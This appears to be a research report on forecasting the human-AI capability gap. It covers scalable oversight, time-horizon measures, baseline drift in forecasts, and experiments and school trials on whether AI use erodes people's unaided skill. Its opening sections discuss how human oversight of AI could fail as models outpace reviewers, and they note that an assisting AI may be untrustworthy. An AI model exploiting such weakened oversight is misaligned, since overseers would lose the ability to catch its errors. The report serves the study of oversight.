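# Forecasting the human side of the human-AI capability gap

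## The capability gap, scalable oversight and the fixed human baseline in forecasts

The human-AI capability gap is the difference between what an AI system and the people supervising it can do on a specified kind of task. Plotted over time, it is the distance between a curve for AI ability and a curve for human ability. On some tasks, AI ability has already passed human ability. When GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, came out in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored about 65% and the best model scored 39%. By 2026, the leading model scored about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*.

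The human figure in that comparison is still the one from 2023. Forecasters usually project changes in AI ability and hold human ability constant. That seems reasonable over a year or two, since people change over careers and generations while models change over months. But many of the people whose ability these forecasts hold constant now use AI every day at work or school. Using it might teach them things, and it might also take away the practice that kept them good. Either effect would change the gap, and might change the date at which people can no longer check AI reliably, even with AI help.

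### What counts as oversight failure

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its behaviour creates a risk. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Sometimes oversight only requires a person who can step in when the system breaks down. More often it requires error detection, in which someone notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. They argue that the success of error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them and how useful the available interventions are.

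The human curve represents the overseer's capability. How easily mistakes can be detected probably depends on the AI curve too, because a stronger system makes fewer crude mistakes, and those that remain are more likely to require a specialist to spot them.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people, usually with AI help, judge the work of AI that is more capable than they are. They rely on the hope that checking work is easier than doing it. A mathematician can follow a proof she could never have found, and a second AI system can point her to a line that looks doubtful. This may be enough when the capability gap is modest, but when it is very large, she may be unable to tell a sound objection from a confused one and would have to take the second system's help on trust too. Researchers use experiments with human judges to study how large the gap can get before these methods stop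 working.

Oversight failure is the point at which the overseer's chance of catching a specified error falls below a target set in advance. Suppose a software firm wants its reviewers to catch 90% of the security holes that testers plant in AI-written code. If the reviewers catch 96% in the first year, 93% in the second and 88% in the third, oversight of that task fails in the third year. If the target were 80%, it would not yet have failed. A forecast of when oversight fails is therefore meaningless unless the forecaster specifies the task, the error and the target, and one AI system can have many failure dates.

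### Whose ability, with or without the AI

Unaided ability is how well a person performs without AI, and assisted performance is how well the person and the AI perform together. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a code reviewer may find more security holes than ever with an AI scanner, but fewer without it than she did three years ago.

Scalable oversight depends on how well people perform with assistance, but their unaided ability still matters. The assistant may share the blind spots of the system under review, or may itself be untrustworthy. In those cases, the person's unaided judgment is the only independent check left.

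Unaided ability can fall short in two ways. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe both in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI wears away the critical thinking and vigilance that supervision needs, and that people who learn a new task with an AI agent may never build the foundations of expertise in it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar worry in 1983, calling it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The World Economic Forum article adds that each jump in capability raises the standard an overseer must meet while removing some of the practice she needs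 to meet it.

Both of these are advocacy pieces, and they state the mechanism with more confidence than the data support. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They find that people working with AI are often more capable than before, but they leave open whether people become less capable once the AI is gone. They count one contested field study in medicine, an analogy from aviation and a number of small or correlational findings as evidence that this happens. They cite a long record of earlier tools, including calculators, that did no such damage as evidence against it.

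A forecast also has to specify whose ability the human curve shows. Top experts are the strongest check a society has on AI, and most of today's top experts learned their trade without it. Working reviewers are the engineers, doctors and auditors who sign off AI output, so the quality of everyday oversight depends on their skill. If trainees never acquire that skill, few people will notice until the trainees become reviewers, and by then they will have no old skill to refresh. The general population matters because every profession recruits from it. Ability in these groups could easily change in different directions. Schoolchildren's test scores could rise while senior security engineers get worse at finding planted flaws, and an average over everybody would hide the decline that matters for oversight.

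### Putting a number on the gap

One common way to express a difference in ability is the Elo rating, a score first used in chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_own)/400))

Here p is a player's expected share of the points (a draw counts as half a win), E_own is that player's rating and E_opponent is the opponent's. With a lead of 100 rating points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and p is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 400 rating points gives 1/1.1, or 91%.

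The formula also applies to oversight if one treats a review as a game that the overseer wins by catching the error. An overseer level with the AI then catches half of the errors. One who is 400 points behind catches 9%, and catching 90% requires a lead of about 380 points. The catch rate depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so it stays the same if the AI and the overseer both gain 50 points in a year. If the AI gains 50 and the overseer loses 50, the difference shifts by 100 points in the AI's favor.

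Elo ratings, however, have no fixed zero, so adding 100 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A whole population of players could therefore lose skill together while the average rating stayed the same. A rating also describes only one game. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability in general has no scale like Celsius, on which each extra unit always means the same increase. If that is right, saying that the gap has doubled means very little without saying which measure is used.

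People can misjudge even the direction in which the gap is changing. On the time horizon, the most cited measure of AI progress, Margondai and colleagues read AI as still behind human professionals but catching up, so they decline to say that the gap "is widening".

### How forecasts hold people still

Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays people to attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI model on the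 whole suite of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon does not measure how long the AI works, nor does it mean that the AI has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

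The people whose times METR uses are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from leading universities. They start each task without prior context, as a new hire would, and METR thinks that someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR represents human ability as a number attached to each task, and its methods page has no provision for changing that number over the years. The updates it logged up to May 2026 include new models, a corrected statistical error and a warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, but no new human timings.

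The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines its milestones by what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses "Automated Coder" for an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone, "Superhuman AI Researcher" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A still later milestone is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

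These definitions are less rigid than METR's, perhaps by accident, because their wording gives no year for the human team. The human baseline can therefore change. If the engineers at an AI company had forgotten how to program without help, the company would reach the Automated Coder milestone sooner with exactly the same AI. However, the methods Lifland and colleagues list for dating the researcher milestone extrapolate measures such as the AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try), the speed-up staff report from using AI, and the share of research tasks AI has taken over. None of the listed methods extrapolates a trend in what researchers can do unaided.

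Benchmarks built on professional work fix the human side more simply, by comparing AI with work that people have already finished and that therefore cannot get better or worse. For GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that Margondai and colleagues discuss, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and compared the results blind. They rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the human expert in just under half of the tasks. The Remote Labor Index makes a similar comparison with paid freelance projects. Margondai and colleagues describe the general situation as AI improving against "a human baseline that does not improve at all".

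### The present pace

METR's original data showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to the January update that enlarged its set of tasks (METR, 2026). Recent models have improved faster. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, or doubled about every three and a half months, according to a note by one of its authors on the measure's limits (METR, 2026).

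The newest measurements, dated 20 November, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Press coverage of that update gives a doubling time of four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, attributes this figure to METR's original plot. The figure cannot be right for the plot as METR first published it, but it fits the models released since. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used similar values, 4 and 4.5 months.

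METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the growth rate on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its judgment.

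This was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts. They all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029.

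It is less clear how much of this pace carries over to oversight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, expresses the same reservation about the Anthropic assessment. But tasks that a computer can check are the ones that least need a human overseer. METR's November update also included work that calls for judgment, and the models did worse there. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weighing arguments and designing tests are close to what an overseer does, so people may still outperform the models on the tasks nearest to oversight.

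### Baseline drift

Measures that express AI ability in units of human ability are vulnerable to what could be called baseline drift. If experts become slower, the measured time horizon grows even though the AI has not improved.

METR's fitted curve for an AI's chance of success is essentially p = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b), where t is the expert's time for a task, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. (Elo's formula has the same form, with the task as the opponent.) If experts need 20% longer for every task, every t is 1.2 times as large, and the same AI results fit the curve only if H is also 1.2 times as large. An AI with a ten-hour horizon would then have a twelve-hour one.

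This effect is small compared with the pace of AI progress. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8 in a year. If experts also slowed by 5% a year and METR timed them afresh each time, the measured factor would be 8.4 and the doubling time would be 3.9 months, a difference too small to notice.

In practice METR keeps the old times for old tasks, so the drift could enter only through new tasks. Contractors hired in 2027 to do a week-long programming task without AI might be slow at it after years of having AI write their code. Letting them use AI would make them fast and shrink the horizon. METR did let people use language models on the machine-learning research tasks in its suite, so its baseline already mixes unaided and assisted performance. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Keeping the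 old times also means that the baseline describes the professionals of a few years ago. If today's reviewers are slower than they were, the real gap is less favourable to them than the published horizon suggests.

Such a drift would probably be undetectable in METR's numbers at present. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The effect of losing a few per cent of skill would be too small to distinguish from such an error. The doubling time was far more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation tried. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that could change the doubling time as well.

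The level of the baseline matters much more when the measure directly compares AI with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's own measure over the same period. A follow-up post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, takes its title from the result for one Claude model, which is equivalent to more than 800,000 years. Under the alternative assumption that well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 36 minutes. The horizon is so sensitive because it depends on where two nearly parallel curves cross, and a small shift in either moves the crossing point a very long way. The estimated date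 of human-level performance moved much less, from early to late 2026.

Drift also matters for forecasts that start from uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to the people using it. Lifland and colleagues preferred this method in August for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. They take uplift minus one, estimate how fast it doubles and extend the trend. Suppose engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it, so that uplift is 2. If their unaided speed then falls by a fifth while their speed with AI stays the same, uplift becomes 2.5. Uplift minus one rises from 1 to 1.5, even though the AI has not changed. A forecaster who read this as AI progress would date the milestone too early, unless the milestone is meant to capture the loss of unaided skill as well.

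To separate the two causes, researchers have to keep measuring how fast people work without AI, which is becoming difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that its method of comparing developers with and without AI had become unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or withheld work that AI would speed up.

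## Experiments that take the AI away after people have used it

Some developers in METR's study refused to work without AI, but in a laboratory experiment, researchers decide who gets AI and when. They usually assign volunteers at random to practise a task with or without an AI assistant, then take the assistant away and give everyone the same test.

With random assignment, the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Nobody has AI during the test, so any real difference in scores must come from what happened during practice. This isolates the effect on unaided ability much better than comparing people who happen to use AI with people who do not. However, a lower score in the AI group does not prove that anyone got worse. People without AI get more practice, so they may improve while the AI group stays the same, which would produce the same gap in scores as a decline in the AI group.

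These experiments also differ from real work in many ways. Most sessions last 15 minutes to an hour, and many pay nothing extra for right answers. Researchers often remove the AI without warning, but people might have used it differently if they had known they would need the skill later. Most researchers also test people immediately, so they cannot tell a lasting loss from a temporary drop.

### Fractions and reading passages

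*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and ending with three-step calculations. The AI group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. Pay did not depend on right answers and anyone could skip a problem without penalty, so Liu and colleagues used skipping to measure persistence.

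Former AI users solved 57% of the test problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But a mistake in the design probably inflated the gap. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, in order to exclude people who could not do fractions at all, but such people in the AI group could still pass by copying the answers. In all, the researchers excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group probably lost more of its weakest members.

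The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this by basing exclusions on three easy problems that everyone got before any AI appeared. The exclusion rates were then almost equal, at 12% and 13%. The control group also got a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, which disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 3 points on an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15. Former AI users skipped 10% of the problems and controls 7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

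The third experiment used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, the American college admissions test. Participants answered five questions with or without AI, then three more without it. On those three, the former AI users answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for controls. They also skipped 8%, compared with 1% for controls, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

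How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it may have been more motivated.

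Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up more easily. One is that people who have watched AI finish problems in seconds come to expect that speed, so solving one by hand feels like more work than it used to. They may then hand more problems to AI, which could make unaided work feel even more tiresome. The other is that people learn what they are capable of by struggling with problems and solving them, so someone who never struggles may give up on a problem she could have solved. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments show only that people skipped more problems, not why.

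### When people know the test is coming

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) gave similar fraction problems to 704 people in the United Kingdom and found no significant loss: people who had practised with AI solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who had practised without it. This time, participants knew in advance that they would be tested without AI. The assistant also gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the complete answer, which fewer than 40% of the people with ordinary access ever did.

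This is weaker evidence against Liu and colleagues than it sounds. Only 283 of the 704 people were in the two groups that matter for this comparison. Maier and colleagues had also planned their study to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, larger than the 0.2 in the second fraction experiment. They estimate that AI access multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.51. A loss as large as the earlier one is well within that interval.

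After each problem, other groups in the same experiment received a short message about how they had used the AI and what that meant for their practice. The message roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer and raised test scores somewhat. Awarding fewer points to people who asked for more help did neither. But the points weren't worth any money, so this result is only weak evidence about what real incentives would do.

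Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid 124 people for correct answers to puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from logical clues. During a 20-minute middle phase, some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. In the final phase, without AI, all groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. But people who had needed to give up only a little for AI help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had access to it. People who thought longer before asking for help gained more skill. After accounting for that, how often they asked made no clear difference. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar correlation from two problem-solving studies.

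People quite often do better with AI, but no better or worse once it is taken away. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a mathematics course in which students with earlier access to AI support got higher homework marks but did about as well as their classmates on the midterm exam without AI. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. Such results show no measurable harm to unaided ability, but an employer who judges staff by their output with AI will overestimate what they can do alone.

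### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning something new. The participants were 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years of coding experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

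Keeping the control group away from AI was difficult. In the first pilot study, about 35% of participants used AI when they were not supposed to, and in the second, about 25% did, even after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Other online experiments that only ask people not to use AI may have the same problem, which would make any harm from AI look smaller than it is.

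In the main study, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the points, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, much larger than the gaps Liu and colleagues found, but its true size is very uncertain because each group had only 26 people. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four people in the control group ran out of time.

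The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors in code, and smallest on code reading. While working, the control group ran into a median of three errors per person, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them alone. Their errors also more often involved the concepts that make Trio different from ordinary Python. Fixing these errors is probably how they learned to debug Trio code.

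Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
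| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who kept asking the assistant to debug were the slowest and scored worst on the quiz. The exact scores mean little because each group had only two to seven people and everyone chose their own approach. The broad split between people who used AI to understand and people who used it to finish is more believable because other experiments found it too.

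### Finding planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, used a task closer to an overseer's work than a quiz is. They asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to look for errors they had planted in code. Each participant first wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third, without knowing that they would have to check the code later. Participants then searched all three programs without any tools.

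They found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen. After statistical adjustment, finding one error took about 33 seconds in their own code, 42 in the AI-assisted code and 87 in the unfamiliar code. False alarms made up 2 to 3% of everything they marked in the first two kinds of code and 13% in the unfamiliar code. If catching an error counts as winning a game, each of the two drops in the catch rate equals a little over 110 Elo points.

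The same people searched all three programs, so general skill cannot explain the difference, but they knew some of the code better than the rest. Participants said they had remembered the original for more than half of the errors they found in their own code, compared with about a third in the AI-assisted code. AI also saved them about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute of checking, so it was well worth using for a program this small.

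The figure for unseen code is more worrying for oversight, because when an AI agent writes a whole system, its reviewer starts with code she did not help to write. Even if her skill is intact, she will catch less than the author would have. All three figures are below the 90% of planted security holes that the software firm in the earlier example wanted its reviewers to catch.

### A gain that lasted a week

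Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI improved students' unaided ability. In a supervised room, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use any AI, and about two thirds of that group used it. On an immediate test without AI, students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they wrote clearer and more relevant essays without AI.

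Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain.

These results probably differ from those of Liu and colleagues partly because the AI replaced different work. On the fraction problems, it did the calculations that students would later need to do on the test. Here it took over some of the drafting, while students spent about 10% more time reading and searching. The multiple-choice tests covered facts and concepts rather than writing. Students also earned lottery tickets for correct answers, so they had a reason to learn.

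The way students used AI mattered here too. Those who mostly had it explain things kept a gain of 0.29 standard deviations on the test a week later. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays in the first session, but the improvement disappeared once they had to write alone. Their test scores did not fall below the control group's, so even this use did no detectable harm to what they knew.

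Contractor and Reyes also combined their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but results varied widely. Losses often came from experiments in which AI could do the practice for the learner, as in the school trial by Bastani and colleagues, and gains often came from AI set up as a tutor. Applying the average to working professionals would be a mistake because many of the systems were designed to teach, while a tool at work is usually meant to get the job done. The Middlebury experiment also kept study time about equal, whereas people outside a laboratory often use AI to spend less time on a task.

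Other experiments with delayed tests have produced conflicting results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), 55 first-year students completed three programming tasks with either ChatGPT or a web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less about it, scoring 41% against 53% on recall questions straight afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. Neither group forgot much in between, so the difference in recall must have arisen during the tasks. But Contractor and Reyes cite two experiments, one on writing cover letters and one on modifying code, in which people who had used AI did better a day or a week later.

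*Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) found that, over seven weeks, students who regularly had to retrieve what they had learned did better than students who studied with AI however they liked. Everyone in the experiment had used AI, so the result is evidence about how to study with it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years of data from a commercial learning platform and reports lower retention in supervised tests after ChatGPT came out, but nobody assigned those students to use AI. For oversight, the most useful study would test whether people can still find errors weeks after they last used AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) compares several of the main experiments and concludes that none can replace such a test.

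### Recording the brain during essay writing

The best-known study of this subject is also one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays over three sessions using a chatbot, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The chatbot group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants returned. Those who had used the chatbot now wrote unaided, and those who had written unaided now used the chatbot. The former chatbot users did not fully return to normal, which the researchers called an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

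Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their comment on the study, calculate that it would have needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The study's researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data, and it is unclear how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. They also counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, which does not measure how active a brain is overall. The study's paper reports the quoting results of the fourth session in opposite directions in two places. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, scientists also warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

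Even with perfect statistics, the first three sessions would mostly show that people think less about an essay when AI writes it. Only the fourth session took the AI away, and it is very little evidence that anyone lost the ability to write, because it had 18 people, changed the conditions for both groups at once and reused topics they had already written about.

### Lost skill, lost effort and giving up

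People can do worse without AI because they lack the skill, put less effort into the problems they attempt, or give up sooner. Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong, so the gap they found partly reflects people giving up. In the second fraction experiment, former AI users got about 79% of the problems they attempted right, and controls got about 83%. The gap is about four points on attempted problems and six points when skipped problems are included, so skipping accounts for roughly a third of it, or less if people mostly skipped problems they would have got wrong anyway.

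People don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes, so the rest is probably a mixture of missed practice and carelessness. Wu and colleagues' puzzle results fit this reading, because when right answers earned money, the people who had had cheap AI were as accurate as everyone else, but slower. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem instead to have lacked the skill. They did worst at debugging, which the AI had given them less chance to practise. They had no Trio skills to lose, so this is never-skilling on a very small scale.

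Overseers are paid to check and usually cannot openly skip a case, but they can approve it without looking hard. Ten participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one summed up the method as "tests pass, zap, done". In the records, a reviewer who gives up looks the same as one who found nothing wrong. So overseers could well try less hard and give up sooner, and their employers might not notice unless they planted errors to test them. But this should be fairly easy to reverse, for example by giving reviewers more time and rewarding them for the errors they catch.

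Missing skills take longer to repair and are most likely to affect trainees and anyone who has to supervise AI working with tools they do not yet know. An engineer who learned to debug ten years ago will not forget how after an hour with a chatbot, but these experiments are too short to show the effect of several years of use.

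## Trials of AI tutors in schools and universities

Trials in schools and universities resemble these laboratory experiments, but they usually last weeks or months, take place in real lessons and sometimes randomly assign whole classes or year groups instead of individuals. If students who learned with an AI tutor score higher on a test taken without it, that is about the best available evidence that AI has raised unaided ability.

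Researchers usually report the result in standard deviations. They divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the spread of scores, which lets them compare trials that used different tests. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations, which is large in education, moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average gain from human tutoring at roughly 0.3, and the usual gain from mathematics software without a chatbot at 0.05 to 0.20. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported a gain of two standard deviations from one-to-one tutoring. Enthusiasts for AI tutors still quote that figure, but tutoring programmes since then have averaged far smaller gains.

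Higher scores during practice with AI are weak evidence of learning, because a student can get full marks by copying correct answers without learning anything.

### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish high schools

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) showed how far practice scores and learning can diverge. The study followed nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey through four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised as usual. Others had either GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to guide students instead of solving problems for them.

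During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the control group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without help. The chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the control group. These percentages are relative to the control group's score, so if the control group had averaged 50 out of 100 on the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged 41.5.

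Unlike the plain chatbot, GPT Tutor withheld full solutions, so students still had to do some of the work, and it had guidance from teachers on the problems, which made it less likely to mislead them. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students copied the plain chatbot's wrong answers onto their practice sheets without understanding them. Bastani and colleagues changed both features at once, so their trial cannot show how much each one mattered. Students in the chatbot group also misjudged how much they had learned, which suggests that people's own reports are a poor measure of whether AI is eroding their skills.

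GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) points out that its users did not do significantly better on the exam than students who had never had AI. The design avoided harm but did not measurably improve skill, although people often cite GPT Tutor as proof that a well-designed tool teaches better.

### Does withholding the answer help?

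Later experiments have not consistently favoured tutors that withhold answers. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, March 2026) found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence on AI in education. The November update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University covered 52, and several of the new studies complicate the findings from Turkey.

In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, 199 American college students got feedback on their work from GPT-5. Those who immediately saw the correct answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Fütterer and colleagues found no significant difference between what German pupils learned from standard ChatGPT and from a version that added prompts about motivation or study strategy. In an older German study, university students with unrestricted access to an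 economics chatbot did better than students who had to wait ten minutes for it, and both groups did better than students with only a textbook.

One possible explanation is that an answer helps people who have already tried the problem but hurts those who would otherwise have tried it. Cao and colleagues' students got feedback on work they had done, while the Turkish students could have the chatbot do the work. This explanation is plausible but unproven. When Singh and colleagues made 97 graduate students write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's, they did no better on the final test than students who could ask for hints straight away.

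### Better teaching or just more of it

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank paper, describes the best-known positive trial, which took place in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. The researchers offered an after-school English programme to students of about 15 at nine schools and chose participants by lottery from those who were interested. Those chosen could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task. The AI was prompted to act as a tutor and not just give answers.

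On a pencil-and-paper test afterwards, the winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the losers. People usually quote this figure, but the test included questions about AI and digital skills, which the losers had less reason to know. The gain in English alone was 0.24. The gain of 0.21 on the schools' ordinary English exam is the most convincing, because the schools ran that exam independently and it covered the whole year's material.

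The control group got no extra teaching, while the winners had up to 18 more hours of supervised English, so an after-school class without AI might have produced much of the same gain. Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test. De Simone and colleagues calculated how much the missing students could have distorted the result and still found a gain. Leaving out the largest school halves the effect to 0.16, which is barely distinguishable from chance. They also projected that a full school year would bring a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, but this assumes that every session adds as much as the last, and longer trials don't support a gain anywhere near that large.

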